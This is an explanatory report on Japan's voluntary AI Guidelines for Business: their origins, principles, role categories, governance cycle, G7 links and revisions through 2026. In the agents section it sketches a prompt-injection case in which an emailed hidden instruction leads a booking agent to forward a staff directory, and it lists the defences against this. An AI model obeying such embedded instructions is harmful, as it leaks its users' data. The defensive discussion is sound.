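# Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and their guiding principles

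## What are the Guidelines, and why did Japan make them voluntary?

The AI Guidelines for Business (AI事業者ガイドライン) are non-binding guidance from the Japanese government for organisations that develop, supply or use artificial intelligence in their work. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications, wrote them with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which is responsible for industrial policy. The first version, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2024), came out on 19 April 2024. The current version, 1.2, is MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), dated 31 March 2026.

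The Guidelines cover any organisation that handles AI in the course of business, whatever its size or sector, including public bodies such as ministries and municipalities. The issuing ministries acknowledge in a footnote that a public body may need a different approach, and since May 2025 the central government has had a separate guideline on how its own staff buy and use generative AI. The core of the Guidelines is a set of ten "common guiding principles", which range from human-centricity to innovation. The principles have no legal force, so a company incurs no penalty merely for ignoring them, though in doing so it may well break another law.

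### Three older documents in one

In April 2016, Japan, then chair of the G7, proposed a set of principles for AI research and development at a meeting of information and communications ministers in Takamatsu. MIC turned the idea into its AI R&D Guidelines in July 2017. Their full title calls them a draft "for International Discussions", and they covered only AI development.

In March 2019 the Cabinet Office published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which describes the kind of society AI should serve. It is based on three values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and leaves businesses to set and follow their own principles for developing and using AI. MIC's AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019 gave businesses reference material for their principles on using AI. METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, which reached version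 1.1 in January 2022, set goals for how companies manage AI internally and gave hypothetical examples of how a company might meet them.

A company that wanted official advice therefore had three sets of guidelines from two ministries, all of which predated ChatGPT. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, the government's expert panel on AI, called for "guardrails" alongside the promotion of AI, as Iino (飯野, 2024) recounts in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a set of METI slides. MIC and METI then merged and updated the three guidelines. According to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024), the merged document's opening philosophies rework the Social Principles, its guiding principles incorporate the two MIC documents, and its chapter on AI governance follows the structure of METI's earlier guidelines.

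About 100 experts from companies, research and civil society contributed to the Guidelines. The public draft dates from December 2023, according to MIC and METI's summary of the first version, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). A consultation from 20 January to 19 February 2024 drew 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. The ministries answered the main ones in *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方* (2024).

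### The case for soft law

Soft law means published rules of conduct that have no legal force and no penalty of their own. In the preface, MIC and METI give three reasons for choosing it, in wording that has not changed since version 1.0. First, Japan looks to AI as an answer to social problems, such as a workforce shrinking as the birth rate falls and the population ages. Second, lawmaking lags behind the speed and complexity of the technology. Third, rules that spell out detailed obligations "might inhibit innovations". The ministries therefore chose what they call a goal-based approach, in which the Guidelines state a result, for instance that an AI system should not discriminate unfairly, and each business decides how to achieve it.

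The first of these reasons explains why the ministries consider slow adoption a serious problem, but it is not an argument against legislation. The second is an objection to any fixed text, voluntary or not, and the ministries respond to it by treating the Guidelines as a "living document" that they revise as needed. The third supports setting goals rather than detailed rules, but a statute can also set goals and leave the means open, so this reason does not settle whether the guidance should be binding.

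Confidence that Japanese companies will comply without compulsion partly fills that gap. The ministries' expert panels discussed this when they met jointly on 14 March 2024 to review the comments, as recorded in the minutes, MIC and METI's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）・AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）・AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第3回）合同会議 議事概要* (2024). Hirano, who chaired one of the panels, recalled telling international meetings that soft law works in Japan, and gave the example of mask-wearing during the pandemic, which no law required. Hirano added that the claim still needed evidence for AI. Another member, Shimamura, pointed out that a firm with a high-risk system can choose not to follow the text, and wanted incentives similar to METI's existing certification for companies that digitise their operations. A third member, Yoshinaga, expected that hard law might eventually have to deal with some of the problems that emerge.

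The preface also appeals to companies' self-interest. MIC and METI warn that a company may lose business opportunities and find it hard to maintain its value if society judges its efforts inadequate.

Businesses must still follow existing laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, and the voluntary part of the Guidelines covers what those laws do not require. During the consultation, Mitsubishi Electric asked why obeying the law was not one of the ten principles. The ministries replied that it ranks above them, since every business must do it anyway.

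### Matching effort to risk

The Guidelines use a risk-based approach, in which the effort a business puts into safeguards should match the likely severity and probability of harm. The business estimates both for the specific use and field before deploying a system. The ministries say that too little care can hurt people and turn the public against AI, while too much can cancel the benefit of using it.

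The Guidelines do not sort uses of AI into classes and attach duties to each, as a risk-based approach does in some legal regimes. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group, urged the ministries to define high-risk uses and recommend impact assessments for them. Its examples included systems that decide whether a person qualifies for housing, a job, credit, education, medical care or insurance. The ministries took note of the proposal but did not adopt it. Two other industry groups pointed out that profiling ranges from sorting people into advertising audiences to deciding on their loans, and asked what level of risk the provisions on human judgment were meant for. The ministries replied that the text does not specify a level because risk depends on the model and the service.

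A group of commenters that included Google and the Japan Deep Learning Association complained that the common principles were not risk-based at all, because they set out what every business "should" do regardless of how much risk it ran. The group said that start-ups with few staff could not manage this. It also predicted that Japanese firms would treat government guidelines as obligatory in practice, while foreign competitors would treat them as optional. The ministries left this comment, too, for future revisions. Elsewhere they relied on a sentence in the draft under which businesses act voluntarily, in light of a system's characteristics, purpose and social context and of their own limited resources. That sentence makes the approach proportionate, but the firm that bears the cost decides what is proportionate.

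### Developers, providers and business users

The Guidelines divide their addressees into three roles.

- An AI developer builds or trains AI models and systems. The work includes collecting and preparing data, and research counts as well.
- An AI provider builds an AI system into an application, product or business process and supplies it to others. The provider may also run the service itself or support customers who run it.
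- An AI business user uses an AI system or service in its work. It should stay within the uses the provider intended, and try to keep the system from harming people outside the business whom it affects.

An organisation's roles depend on its activities, so it can hold two or all three, and the ministries allow for different departments of one firm to hold different roles. Iino gives the example of a cancer-diagnosis system that highlights suspicious areas during an endoscopy. Company A's AI department develops the system, the company's medical IT department provides it to hospitals, and the hospitals are the business users.

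Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower task, makes such overlaps common. Version 1.2 of the Guidelines counts fine-tuning among the developer's tasks, which the definition in version 1.0 did not mention. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's language model on legal documents, builds it into a contract-checking product and sells the product is a developer for the first step and a provider for the rest. If its own lawyers use the product, it is also a business user. Google and the Asia Internet Coalition Japan, a group of internet companies, had argued in 2024 that choosing a suitable model to train further was the provider's job. The ministries left the item in the developers' chapter and pointed to a footnote saying that providers and users might also fine-tune models.

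Two groups fall outside the Guidelines' scope. "Non-business users" are people who use AI in private life, or who do not use it directly in business but benefit or suffer from it, such as the patient undergoing an endoscopy or a job applicant whose form an AI system has screened. "Data providers" are the companies and individuals that supply data for AI. Both exclusions drew objections, and some individuals found it perverse to leave out the people who might be harmed. The ministries replied that they were writing for businesses, and added a sentence clarifying that the text covers what businesses need to do for non-business users. They also rewrote the passage on data so that responsibility rests with whoever obtains the data and uses it in AI, and promised to keep the question of data providers under review.

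Google, the US Chamber of Commerce, LY Corporation (the company behind LINE and Yahoo! Japan) and others also objected to the categories themselves, warning that a classification peculiar to Japan would cause needless confusion. The usual international categories are developers, deployers and users, and a deployer in that sense can be an "AI business user" in Japan. The ministries kept their classification. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a paper on the latest update, lists experts' comments, including that the role categories may need review to check that they still reflect reality.

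### Why, what and how

MIC and METI organize the Guidelines around three questions. The "why" is the society Japan wants, expressed in the three values inherited from 2019. The "what" is the guiding principles. The main text covers both. Part 1 defines terms, Part 2 is for everyone, and Parts 3 to 5 add points for developers, providers and business users in turn. A separate appendix covers the "how" with methods, examples and references.

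On training data, the main text says developers should collect data properly and follow the law when handling personal information and other people's intellectual property. The appendix gives more practical advice. The extract that Iino reproduces suggests checking the data for personal, confidential or copyrighted material, and names one technique for this, named-entity extraction, which picks out things like the names of people and places. It also recommends that developers set a standard of accuracy in advance and retrain the model if it falls below that. Elsewhere, the appendix has a checklist, worksheets that a firm can adapt, and an example that follows an imaginary recruitment system through all three roles.

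So much practical detail is unusual for soft law. At the March 2024 meeting, Yoshinaga reported often hearing from businesses that the draft contained too many requirements. According to the minutes, Yoshinaga replied that the cases and checklist items are only examples, and that each business should start with what it can do.

### What the consultation changed

Companies and trade bodies mostly welcomed the choice of soft law but asked for weaker wording. The draft had stated that businesses have a duty to use AI to develop human society for the better. Several industry groups called that excessive for a voluntary document, so the ministries changed the text to say that businesses should recognise how much AI affects society and "be conscious of" using it for good. To address a concern about smaller firms' workload, the ministries also added that documentation need not be on paper or in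 any set format. For some of the business user's duties to inform others, they required only what is reasonable.

The ministries kept other passages despite objections. Keidanren (the main business federation), Microsoft and others wanted wording that could not be read as requiring human judgment at all times. The ministries kept their sentence because, they said, a business does need to consider whether a human should step in. Workday, Microsoft and BSA opposed the appendix's references to external audits because there were no agreed standards for auditing AI yet. The ministries only noted this objection.

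Industry groups disagreed about how long businesses should keep logs. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted records of training material kept long enough for rights holders to seek redress, while the Asia Internet Coalition Japan saw long retention as a privacy risk. The ministries set no retention period but listed factors a business should consider when choosing one, including the investigation of accidents and the importance of logs as evidence in claims for damages.

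In their comments, creators and publishers called for a ban on training with works whose owners had not agreed, for licences and payment, for a right to opt out, and for penalties. Publishers' bodies and anti-piracy lawyers asked for a rule against knowingly training on pirated copies, and cited an estimate that manga piracy sites had done about 382 billion yen of damage in 2023. Some individuals wanted generative AI banned. The ministries conceded almost nothing, answering that the Guidelines already assume compliance with the law, which in their view covers illegal training data, and that a subcommittee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs was dealing with copyright. The Guidelines now refer to its work in a footnote. The published record groups comments by theme and gives no count for each position, so it doesn't show how many of the 3,506 individual comments asked for binding rules.

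## What do the ten principles ask, and of whom?

Part 2 of MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) begins with three values carried over from 2019, which the ministries call "basic philosophies". Dignity means that people use AI as a tool to extend their own abilities, without depending on it so heavily that it controls their behaviour. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own idea of well-being. Sustainability means using AI to reduce social disparities and tackle problems such as climate change. The ministries treat these as permanent goals, even as the technology changes.

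A company could agree with all three and still not know what to do, so the ministries derive the ten common guiding principles from them. Each business carries out the first seven itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries expect it to pursue the last three (education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation) together with society, including governments and local communities. The wording of the English translation also gets weaker down the list, though this changes only the emphasis because the guidelines are voluntary. A business "should" respect human rights and avoid harm under the first two principles. "It is important" that it acts as described under the next five, and it "is expected to" contribute to the last three.

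### From human-centricity to security

Human-centricity is the broadest principle and the foundation for the rest. A business should not violate human rights under Japan's constitution or international standards. It should also not develop, provide or use AI that is meant to manipulate people's decisions, thinking or emotions, or that influences them without their noticing. The Japanese wording is a little narrower than the English translation. A worksheet in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026), a set of slides on the appendix, includes a question about systems that aim to manipulate people "unduly" (不当に), a qualifier that presumably allows ordinary advertising.

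The other items under this principle are softer. A business should guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, and take care with AI outputs that could affect an election. It should take measures against disinformation, make its systems easy for vulnerable people to use, and give users sensible default settings and options they can understand. It should use lighter models or ones that suit the task to limit the environmental impact. When it profiles people in a field where their rights are at stake, it should keep the results as accurate as possible and consider the harm they could do.

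Safety means avoiding harm to people's lives, bodies, minds and property, and to the environment. A system should be accurate enough for its purpose and keep working under varied conditions. Humans should be able to control it "as necessary", depending on how severe and how likely a violation of someone's rights would be. The business analyses the risks and decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each one. It also plans what to do if the system becomes unsafe. The principle also covers training data, which should be accurate, up to date where that matters, and free of pirated copies.

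On fairness, the ministries accept that some bias is unavoidable. A business should first look for sources of bias, including the training data, the algorithm, users' prompts and any outside service the model draws on. Then, before developing, supplying or using the system, it should judge whether the bias it cannot remove is acceptable, given respect for human rights and different cultures. The entry has no statistical test or threshold for this, so two companies could measure the same gap between groups and reach opposite conclusions. The business should also consider having a person intervene rather than letting AI decide alone, with measures to keep automation bias from swaying that person.

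The privacy entry is short because the Act on the Protection of Personal Information already covers most of the subject. A business should also publish a privacy policy and consider what people can legitimately expect in the setting where it uses AI. Under the security principle, it should take measures that are reasonable given current technology and keep up with new methods of attack. The ministries warn that nobody can remove every vulnerability, since tiny changes to the input data can make a system decide wrongly.

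### Transparency and accountability

Other bodies define "transparency" and "accountability" in various ways. The ministries note in a footnote that NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes transparency (what happened in a system) from explainability (how it reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision, and what the decision means to the user). The Guidelines use "transparency" for everything to do with disclosing information, and "accountability" for "taking actual and legal responsibilities for AI" and the groundwork that makes this possible.

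For transparency, a business should keep logs of training, inputs and outputs, and the grounds for the system's decisions, so that someone can check them later. It should tell the people concerned that it uses AI and for what purpose, how it collected the data and trained the model, and what the system can and can't do. It does not have to reveal algorithms or source code, and it may protect trade secrets.

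For accountability, a business should appoint a person responsible, make data and decisions traceable to their origin, and agree with other businesses on who is responsible for what. It should also keep documents for a set period and, where necessary, give people a way to report wrong outputs.

In practice, accountability overlaps with disclosure, since one of its main items is to explain regularly to stakeholders how the business follows the ten principles. The two differ more clearly in purpose. Logs and notices let others see what a system does, while a named person and a settled division of responsibility give them someone to hold responsible for it.

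Both principles come with qualifiers, unlike the rule against manipulation. A business should provide information "to the reasonable extent necessary and technically possible", trace data and decisions to a similar extent, and keep logs as far as the amount and content of the data allow. Some flexibility makes sense, because storing every exchange with a busy chatbot is expensive and can threaten privacy. But a company that keeps very few logs could still claim to follow the principle, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise without the logs.

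### The three principles pursued with society

Under education and literacy, a business should make sure its staff know enough about AI for the work they do with it. The ministries also want businesses to discuss retraining as generative AI changes the division of work between people and machines, and to offer learning that suits different generations. Under innovation, a business should cooperate with universities and government, make its systems work with other companies' systems, and comply with standard specifications where they exist. It should also share information, but only as far as this doesn't hinder its own innovation.

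The principle on fair competition is a single sentence. The ministries expect each business to "maintain the fair competitive environment surrounding AI" so that new services appear, the economy keeps growing and social problems are solved. It is the only principle with no numbered items beneath it; the others have between one and six each. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026), the summary slides, excerpts the other nine principles but includes this one in full. The appendix lists the concentration of data and profits among the risks of AI, but the principle mentions neither. It also doesn't address whether a company may sign an exclusive deal for training data or bundle an AI assistant with its office software, so the company has to look to competition law.

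### Extra items for each role

The ten principles apply to developers, providers and business users. Table 1, at the end of the list, adds what the ministries call "important matters" for each role, and Parts 3 to 5 explain them. Each matter has a code made up of the role's initial, the number of the principle and a Roman numeral. For example, "D-2) i." is the first item for developers under the second principle, safety. Under this item, developers should collect training data properly, handle it lawfully and consider controls on who can access it. The same item also appears under privacy.

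Developers have twelve items in addition to the common principles, providers eleven and business users seven. This fits the ministries' view that developers have the most direct influence on what a model produces, because they can design and change it. Human-centricity, education and fair competition have no extra items for any role, and innovation has one for developers only. Where the table shows a dash, the common principle still applies.

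Many of the items are about passing information along. Developers tell providers about foreseeable risks and the range of uses they consider safe. Providers keep within that range and tell business users about the system's limits, faults and updates. Business users follow the provider's instructions and, when someone asks for an explanation, tell the provider and developer what they need to explain. If one business doesn't pass information on, the next may be unable to do its part.

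### The governance cycle

The principles describe results, and the last section of Part 2 describes how a company might organise itself to achieve them. The ministries call this five-step method "agile governance" and contrast it with following fixed rules and procedures.

1. The business analyses the benefits and risks of the system, what society will accept, and its own experience with AI.
2. It decides whether to go ahead at all. If it does, it considers setting goals, for example in a published AI policy.
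3. It designs an "AI management system", meaning the people and procedures that will achieve those goals, and puts it into operation. It also informs outsiders about the goals and its progress.
4. It monitors whether the arrangements work and improves them.
5. It repeats the analysis as laws, technology and public attitudes change, and revises the goals where necessary.

Appendix 2 divides the cycle into 14 "behavioural goals", listed in MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026). Under system design, for instance, a business should measure how far it falls short of its goals, train the people who manage AI, and work with other businesses in the chain. Each goal comes with practical advice and invented examples. The appendix also describes what ten companies and the city of Kobe do in practice.

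The ministries put senior management in charge and urge them to see governance as an investment rather than a cost. Giving management this responsibility makes sense for decisions such as whether to launch a product, but it also means that the company sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. In the two behavioural goals that directly concern outsiders, the ministries ask the company only to consider disclosing its governance practices and to consider the opinions of outside stakeholders.

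To apply the guidelines, a company goes through a checklist that summarises the main text, then uses a worksheet to decide on specific measures. The worksheet rephrases the principles as questions, such as whether the company has taken measures against automation bias. It has space for what the company will do, how other businesses are involved, and the date of the last review. If an item doesn't apply, the company writes down why. Before starting, the company names one person to fill in the worksheet, another to check that the work happens, and a third to take responsibility, although in a small firm one person may have more than one of these roles.

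MIC's *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.01* (2024), an earlier edition of the appendix, advises businesses to identify which matters need effort and which do not. According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), a draft handbook and a chatbot for applying the Guidelines were under consideration.

### An example: screening job applicants

In the appendix's recruitment example, Company A's development department trains a model on past applications and hiring decisions, and recruiters across the company's group use it to help judge new applications. All three roles are within the group, so few of the items require an agreement with an outsider.

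Suppose instead that a software firm fine-tunes someone else's language model on past job applications and sells it to a hotel chain as a screening service. The firm is both developer and provider, the hotel chain is the business user, and the applicants are non-business users. The main items under four of the principles would apply as follows.

| Principle | Software firm as developer | Software firm as provider | Hotel chain as business user |
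|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Train on representative data and check for unfair bias (D-3) | Monitor inputs, outputs and the grounds for decisions (P-3) | Avoid biased inputs and prompts, and take responsibility for using the result (U-3) |
| Privacy | Handle past applications lawfully and consider access controls (D-2, D-4) | Restrict access to personal data and respond to violations (P-4) | Avoid entering personal data improperly (U-4) |
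| Transparency | Keep records of the development work (D-6) | Explain the system's uses, risks, faults and updates (P-6) | Inform the people concerned when a result feeds into a decision (U-6) |
| Accountability | Document the data, labelling and algorithms (D-7) | Write the terms of service and present a privacy policy (P-7) | Tell applicants about the AI, have a person judge, and explain on request (U-7) |

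If the past applications come from hotels whose managers rarely hired women for the night desk, a model trained on those decisions may learn to do the same. Deleting the applicants' gender may not help, because the model can infer it from other details, such as the name of a women's university. The ministries warn about this hidden bias in a footnote. They define unfair bias as a disadvantage to particular people or groups "that cannot be rationally explained". The firm may have a rational explanation if fewer women pass because fewer have a licence that the job requires, but not if the gap comes from the old managers' preferences.

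To check for this problem by comparing results for men and women, the firm needs to know the applicants' gender, which may be more personal data than it needs for the screening itself. The ministries recognise that accuracy, privacy, fairness and transparency can conflict, and leave the developer to decide what to do, based on its business risks and the effect on society.

The privacy item is hard for the hotel chain to apply as written. A job application consists largely of personal data, so the chain has to enter some. Whether it does so "improperly" depends on privacy law and the firm's terms of service.

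The chain's most demanding task is explaining its evaluations to applicants. Under U-7) i., a business that uses AI output to help evaluate a person should notify that person, follow procedures to keep the result accurate and fair, and have a human make a reasonable judgment that takes automation bias into account. The chain should also give an explanation to any applicant who asks, but it did not build the model and may not know why someone got a low score. The ministries tell business users to get help from the provider in such cases, but don't specify how much help the provider owes or how quickly. They also consider it "desirable" to respond appropriately to people whom an AI evaluation has put at a disadvantage. However, a business has to obey a court order to disclose information.

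Each company would run the governance cycle for its own part. The software firm might decide at the outset not to sell a system that rejects people automatically, and set a limit on unexplained gaps in pass rates between groups. It would then assign staff to monitor those rates and fix the model if a gap exceeds the limit. The hotel chain might aim to have a recruiter read every application the system marks down, and check whether recruiters ever disagree with the system. If they never do, automation bias is one possible reason. If the chain started using the service to hire cooks instead of receptionists, both companies would need to repeat the risk analysis, because the firm tested the model for a different job.

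None of this settles who pays if a rejected applicant shows that the system discriminated. Under the accountability principle, businesses clarify who is responsible for what through contracts or "social promises", the ministries' term for voluntary commitments. Appendix 6 sorts AI contracts into three types: using a general-purpose service, customising one, and developing something new. It advises the parties to address new kinds of risk, reasonable explanations and objective evidence in case of an accident.

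If the chain buys the standard service, the software firm writes the terms and the chain complies with them, so the firm may in effect decide how to divide responsibility. If the firm fine-tunes the model on the chain's own records, they have more to negotiate, including whether the firm may reuse those records or the resulting model for other customers. The applicants take no part in setting the terms in either case, although the terms affect how good an explanation the chain can give them.

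## What comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, and what have the revisions changed?

Besides the ten common principles, the Guidelines contain a second set of expectations, for "advanced AI systems". The G7 countries wrote these expectations in the Hiroshima AI Process, which they began under Japan's presidency in 2023 to discuss international rules for generative AI. "Advanced AI systems" means the most advanced systems, including the newest foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks). The definition has no threshold for size or computing power, so a company has to judge for itself whether its system counts.

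### From the G7 summit to the Guidelines

Prime Minister Kishida proposed the process at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, according to Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan, 2024). In October the G7 leaders agreed on eleven principles for organisations developing advanced AI systems, and on a code of conduct that explains how to act on each. Under the code, a developer should test a model for risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what the model can and can't do, and work on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content.

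In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers brought these texts together in a "Comprehensive Policy Framework". They extended the eleven principles to everyone who works with advanced AI, as far as each principle applies to them. They also added a twelfth, on promoting responsible use, for example by improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks.

The twelve principles for all AI actors are in Part 2 D of the Guidelines, between the ten common principles and the governance cycle. The code of conduct is in Part 3, the developers' chapter, and again in Appendix 3, which accompanies that chapter. A company that only provides or uses an advanced system therefore needs Part 2 D, while the system's developer also needs the code.

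Version 1.2 changed how the G7 material appears. Part 2 D was previously titled "Common Guiding Principles for AI Business actors involved in advanced AI systems", and MIC and METI restated the principles there as things those businesses should do. It now uses the title and text of the G7 principles. The ministries made the same change in Appendix 3, where the heading had been "matters to be observed" in developing advanced AI.

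This makes it easier for a multinational company to check that it follows both documents, since it no longer has to compare two wordings. But the G7 countries didn't write their text around Japan's three roles, so a provider or business user still has to work out which of the twelve principles apply to it, and how far.

### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 also wanted a way to check whether companies follow the code, and in March 2024 its ministers committed to developing one with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD ran a pilot that summer, according to Brookings, a US think tank. The result is a voluntary questionnaire based on the code's eleven actions, and the OECD publishes the answers.

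MIC's *Reporting Framework* dates the framework's launch to 7 February 2025 and the first 19 responses to April. By March 2026, 25 organisations had responded, including nine Japanese companies, according to a footnote in the Guidelines. The table of submissions in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) includes reports from the Japanese firms ABEJA (10 pages) and Hitachi (18 pages), and from Amazon (23 pages).

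The OECD released a simpler questionnaire in mid-2026, with more tick-box answers and new questions about AI agents. It received 31 reports between June and September, according to its post *Inside AI risk management* (23 November 2026). Some organisations may have reported both in this round and in the earlier one, which drew 25 reports, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

Of those 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of the 26 describe specific ways of identifying the risks. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. That is low, since much of the harm an agent can do depends on what it can access.

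The companies reported these figures themselves. The OECD makes each organisation responsible for the accuracy of its report, and warns that listing a report does not mean the OECD endorses the organisation's practices or certifies that it complies with the code. Still, a published report gives customers and researchers specific claims to check, unlike a worksheet kept inside the company.

### Versions 1.01 and 1.1

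The ministries have revised the Guidelines three times, issuing version 1.01 on 22 November 2024, version 1.1 on 28 March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Version 1.1 was the first to divide the risks in the appendix into technical risks, which come from how AI works, and social risks, which come from its effects on people and institutions. The ministries also updated the advice on contracts and generative AI, and added examples from start-ups and municipalities.

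Members of METI's expert panel disagreed about which risks companies should have to consider. According to METI's minutes of a February 2025 meeting, *第 5回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025), one view was that elections were a matter for policymakers and that the ministries should delete the passage on them. Other comments made similar points about job losses and the concentration of data and profits. One suggestion was to rename "loss of employment" as a risk of unemployment for workers and pair it with retraining, so that employers could see how to address it.

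The appendix still lists harm to democracy and the concentration of data and profits. One argument for keeping them is that a company that builds a tool for making campaign videos can affect an election even though it doesn't make election policy. But the objection was partly that a firm learns little from a listed risk it can't act on.

The same minutes mention a checklist for AI contracts that METI had published two days earlier. The checklist is meant to help the parties divide benefits and risks fairly. METI's previous contract guidelines dated from 2019, before generative AI was in wide use.

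METI's *第 6回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025) records that panel members in March 2025 praised the draft of version 1.1 as clearer and more practical. It also records one comment cautioning that the company examples do not mean the government has approved those companies' methods.

### AI agents and physical AI

The opening remarks at the November 2025 panel meeting described the Guidelines' content and volume as excessively bloated, according to METI's *第七回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2025). But the ministries also wanted to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and robots controlled by AI.

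METI's *第八回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026) records one panel comment from February 2026 that agents could be mentioned, but that it would be better to leave their definition and specific risks for a later year. The ministries still included a definition in version 1.2, which describes an AI agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". According to a footnote, "autonomously" includes systems with only a certain degree of autonomy, so an assistant that books a trip but asks before paying would count.

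Version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business postpones a fuller treatment of "agentic AI", in which several agents work together on a larger goal. It describes the concept in a footnote and warns that agentic AI may amplify the risks.

The Japanese and English definitions of physical AI differ. The ministries' slides of 12 March 2026 define it as a system that uses sensors to gather information about its physical surroundings, decides autonomously how best to reach a set objective, and acts on the real world through motors or other actuators, for example by moving or handling objects. The provisional English translation of version 1.2 leaves out the actuators and describes the system as acting "without human intervention". Read literally, the English definition could include software that never moves anything and exclude a robot whose operator approves each movement. The ministries tell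 readers to rely on the Japanese original.

At a joint meeting that month, Hirano compared physical AI to an older definition of a robot as having sensors, a control system and a drive system. Hirano said AI improves the control system, and also the sensing because newer models can combine information from many sources. MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第 32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第 30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026) records the comparison.

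The ministries added several risks to the appendix:

- An agent may do something that nobody intended.
- Agents and physical AI take in information from many sources and connect to many other systems, which gives attackers more ways in. Some attacks consist of ordinary language.
- Their internal structure is complex, which can make them harder to control.
- An agent that works with outside systems may send them internal data, including the contents of databases it can reach.
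- People can use agents to write malicious code.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to book business trips. The agent reads staff emails to find out who is travelling, compares hotels and pays with a company card. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the staff directory to an outside address. If the agent treats the email's contents as an order, it may forward the directory.

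Much of the advice in version 1.2 aims to limit the damage in such a case. Under least privilege, an agent has only the permissions it needs, so the booking agent might be able to read the travel calendar but not send files outside the company. Data minimisation means giving it only the data it needs, which would rule out access to the full staff directory. Where a mistake could do serious harm, a person should make the decision. For an expensive, non-refundable booking, the provider would build in an approval step and the company would decide who approves.

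The ministries give each role some further tasks. Developers should check that a model they build on is genuine, in case someone has tampered with it. Providers should restrict the outside tools an agent can use, check the reliability of open-source suppliers and delete personal data left on a robot's hardware. Business users should regularly review what an agent has done. If they use agents to write software, they should also keep enough in-house expertise to maintain that software.

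Panel members had asked for more in early March. Their comments in METI's *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026) included requests for sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment), fail-safe design in physical AI, and basic ideas on how to divide responsibility between people and agents. They also included a request that the security principle itself name specific measures.

### Explanations, alignment and discrimination

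In version 1.2, the ministries newly tell developers that the reasons a language model gives for its output are only a plausible account and don't explain how it reached its decision. If a rejected job applicant asks a hotel chain for an explanation, asking the screening system why it gave a low score therefore isn't enough. Records of the inputs, the criteria and the recruiter's judgment are better evidence, which makes the Guidelines' advice on logs more important.

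The ministries also settled who is responsible for some tasks. Developers handle alignment, which means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values, when it involves further training of the model. Providers are responsible for guardrails, which limit what the system accepts or produces, and for designing safe prompts. This division reflects what each can do, since a provider that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it.

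The ministries made a similar distinction for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system looks up documents to use in its answer. Version 1.2 defines training as setting or improving a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Looking up documents doesn't change those numbers, so it counts as using the model, and the ministries treat setting up RAG as the provider's job. They also deleted advice that presented RAG as a remedy for bias, because the documents may be biased too.

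In practice, the line between providers and users may shift. At the joint meeting, Nakagawa, a member of MIC's panel, pointed out that many companies want to build their own RAG systems, in some cases because they don't fully trust the provider. A company that does this takes on work that the Guidelines assign to providers, even if it thinks of itself as a user.

The ministries moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, reasoning that deciding whether an output is discriminatory takes legal and ethical judgment as well as technical analysis. Biased output remains a technical risk. In the hiring example, the gap in pass rates is a technical finding, but whether the gap is unfair is a legal and ethical question.

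The new category changes little about what companies have to do. The table of risks and principles still links discriminatory output to the same fairness items for developers, providers and business users. But the category may change who takes part, because a company that reads it carefully would bring in its lawyers or personnel staff rather than leave the question to engineers.

The ministries also made smaller changes. They added the risks that cameras and speech recognition invade privacy, that people become psychologically dependent on AI, and that companies break the law by using generative AI for work that requires a professional licence. They noted, too, that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) can sometimes be useful.

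### The version planned for March 2027

Work on the next version began in August 2026, when the ministries set up a working group on the risks of AI. Its charter, MIC and METI's *「ＡＩによるリスク」の検討ワーキンググループ 開催要綱* (2026), limits the group to ten pages of the appendix that list and classify the risks. Nakagawa chairs the group, whose nine members include people from SoftBank, Rakuten, the insurer Tokio Marine and the health technology company Ubie. The charter requires members to be neutral and to rely on their expertise.

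A separate proposal covers safeguards for agents. The secretariat, which the two ministries run with the AI Safety Institute, presented it to MIC's panel on 30 October. The secretariat acknowledged that the advice in version 1.2 was basic and lacked a clear structure because it had been attached to older material, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026).

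The proposal has six groups of safeguards: permissions and misuse, control of autonomous actions, the data an agent learns from or remembers, connections to other services and agents, safety, and preventing overreliance. For each one, the secretariat sets out what developers, providers and business users would do. Three of the safeguards look like this:

| Safeguard | Developer | Provider | Business user |
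|---|---|---|---|
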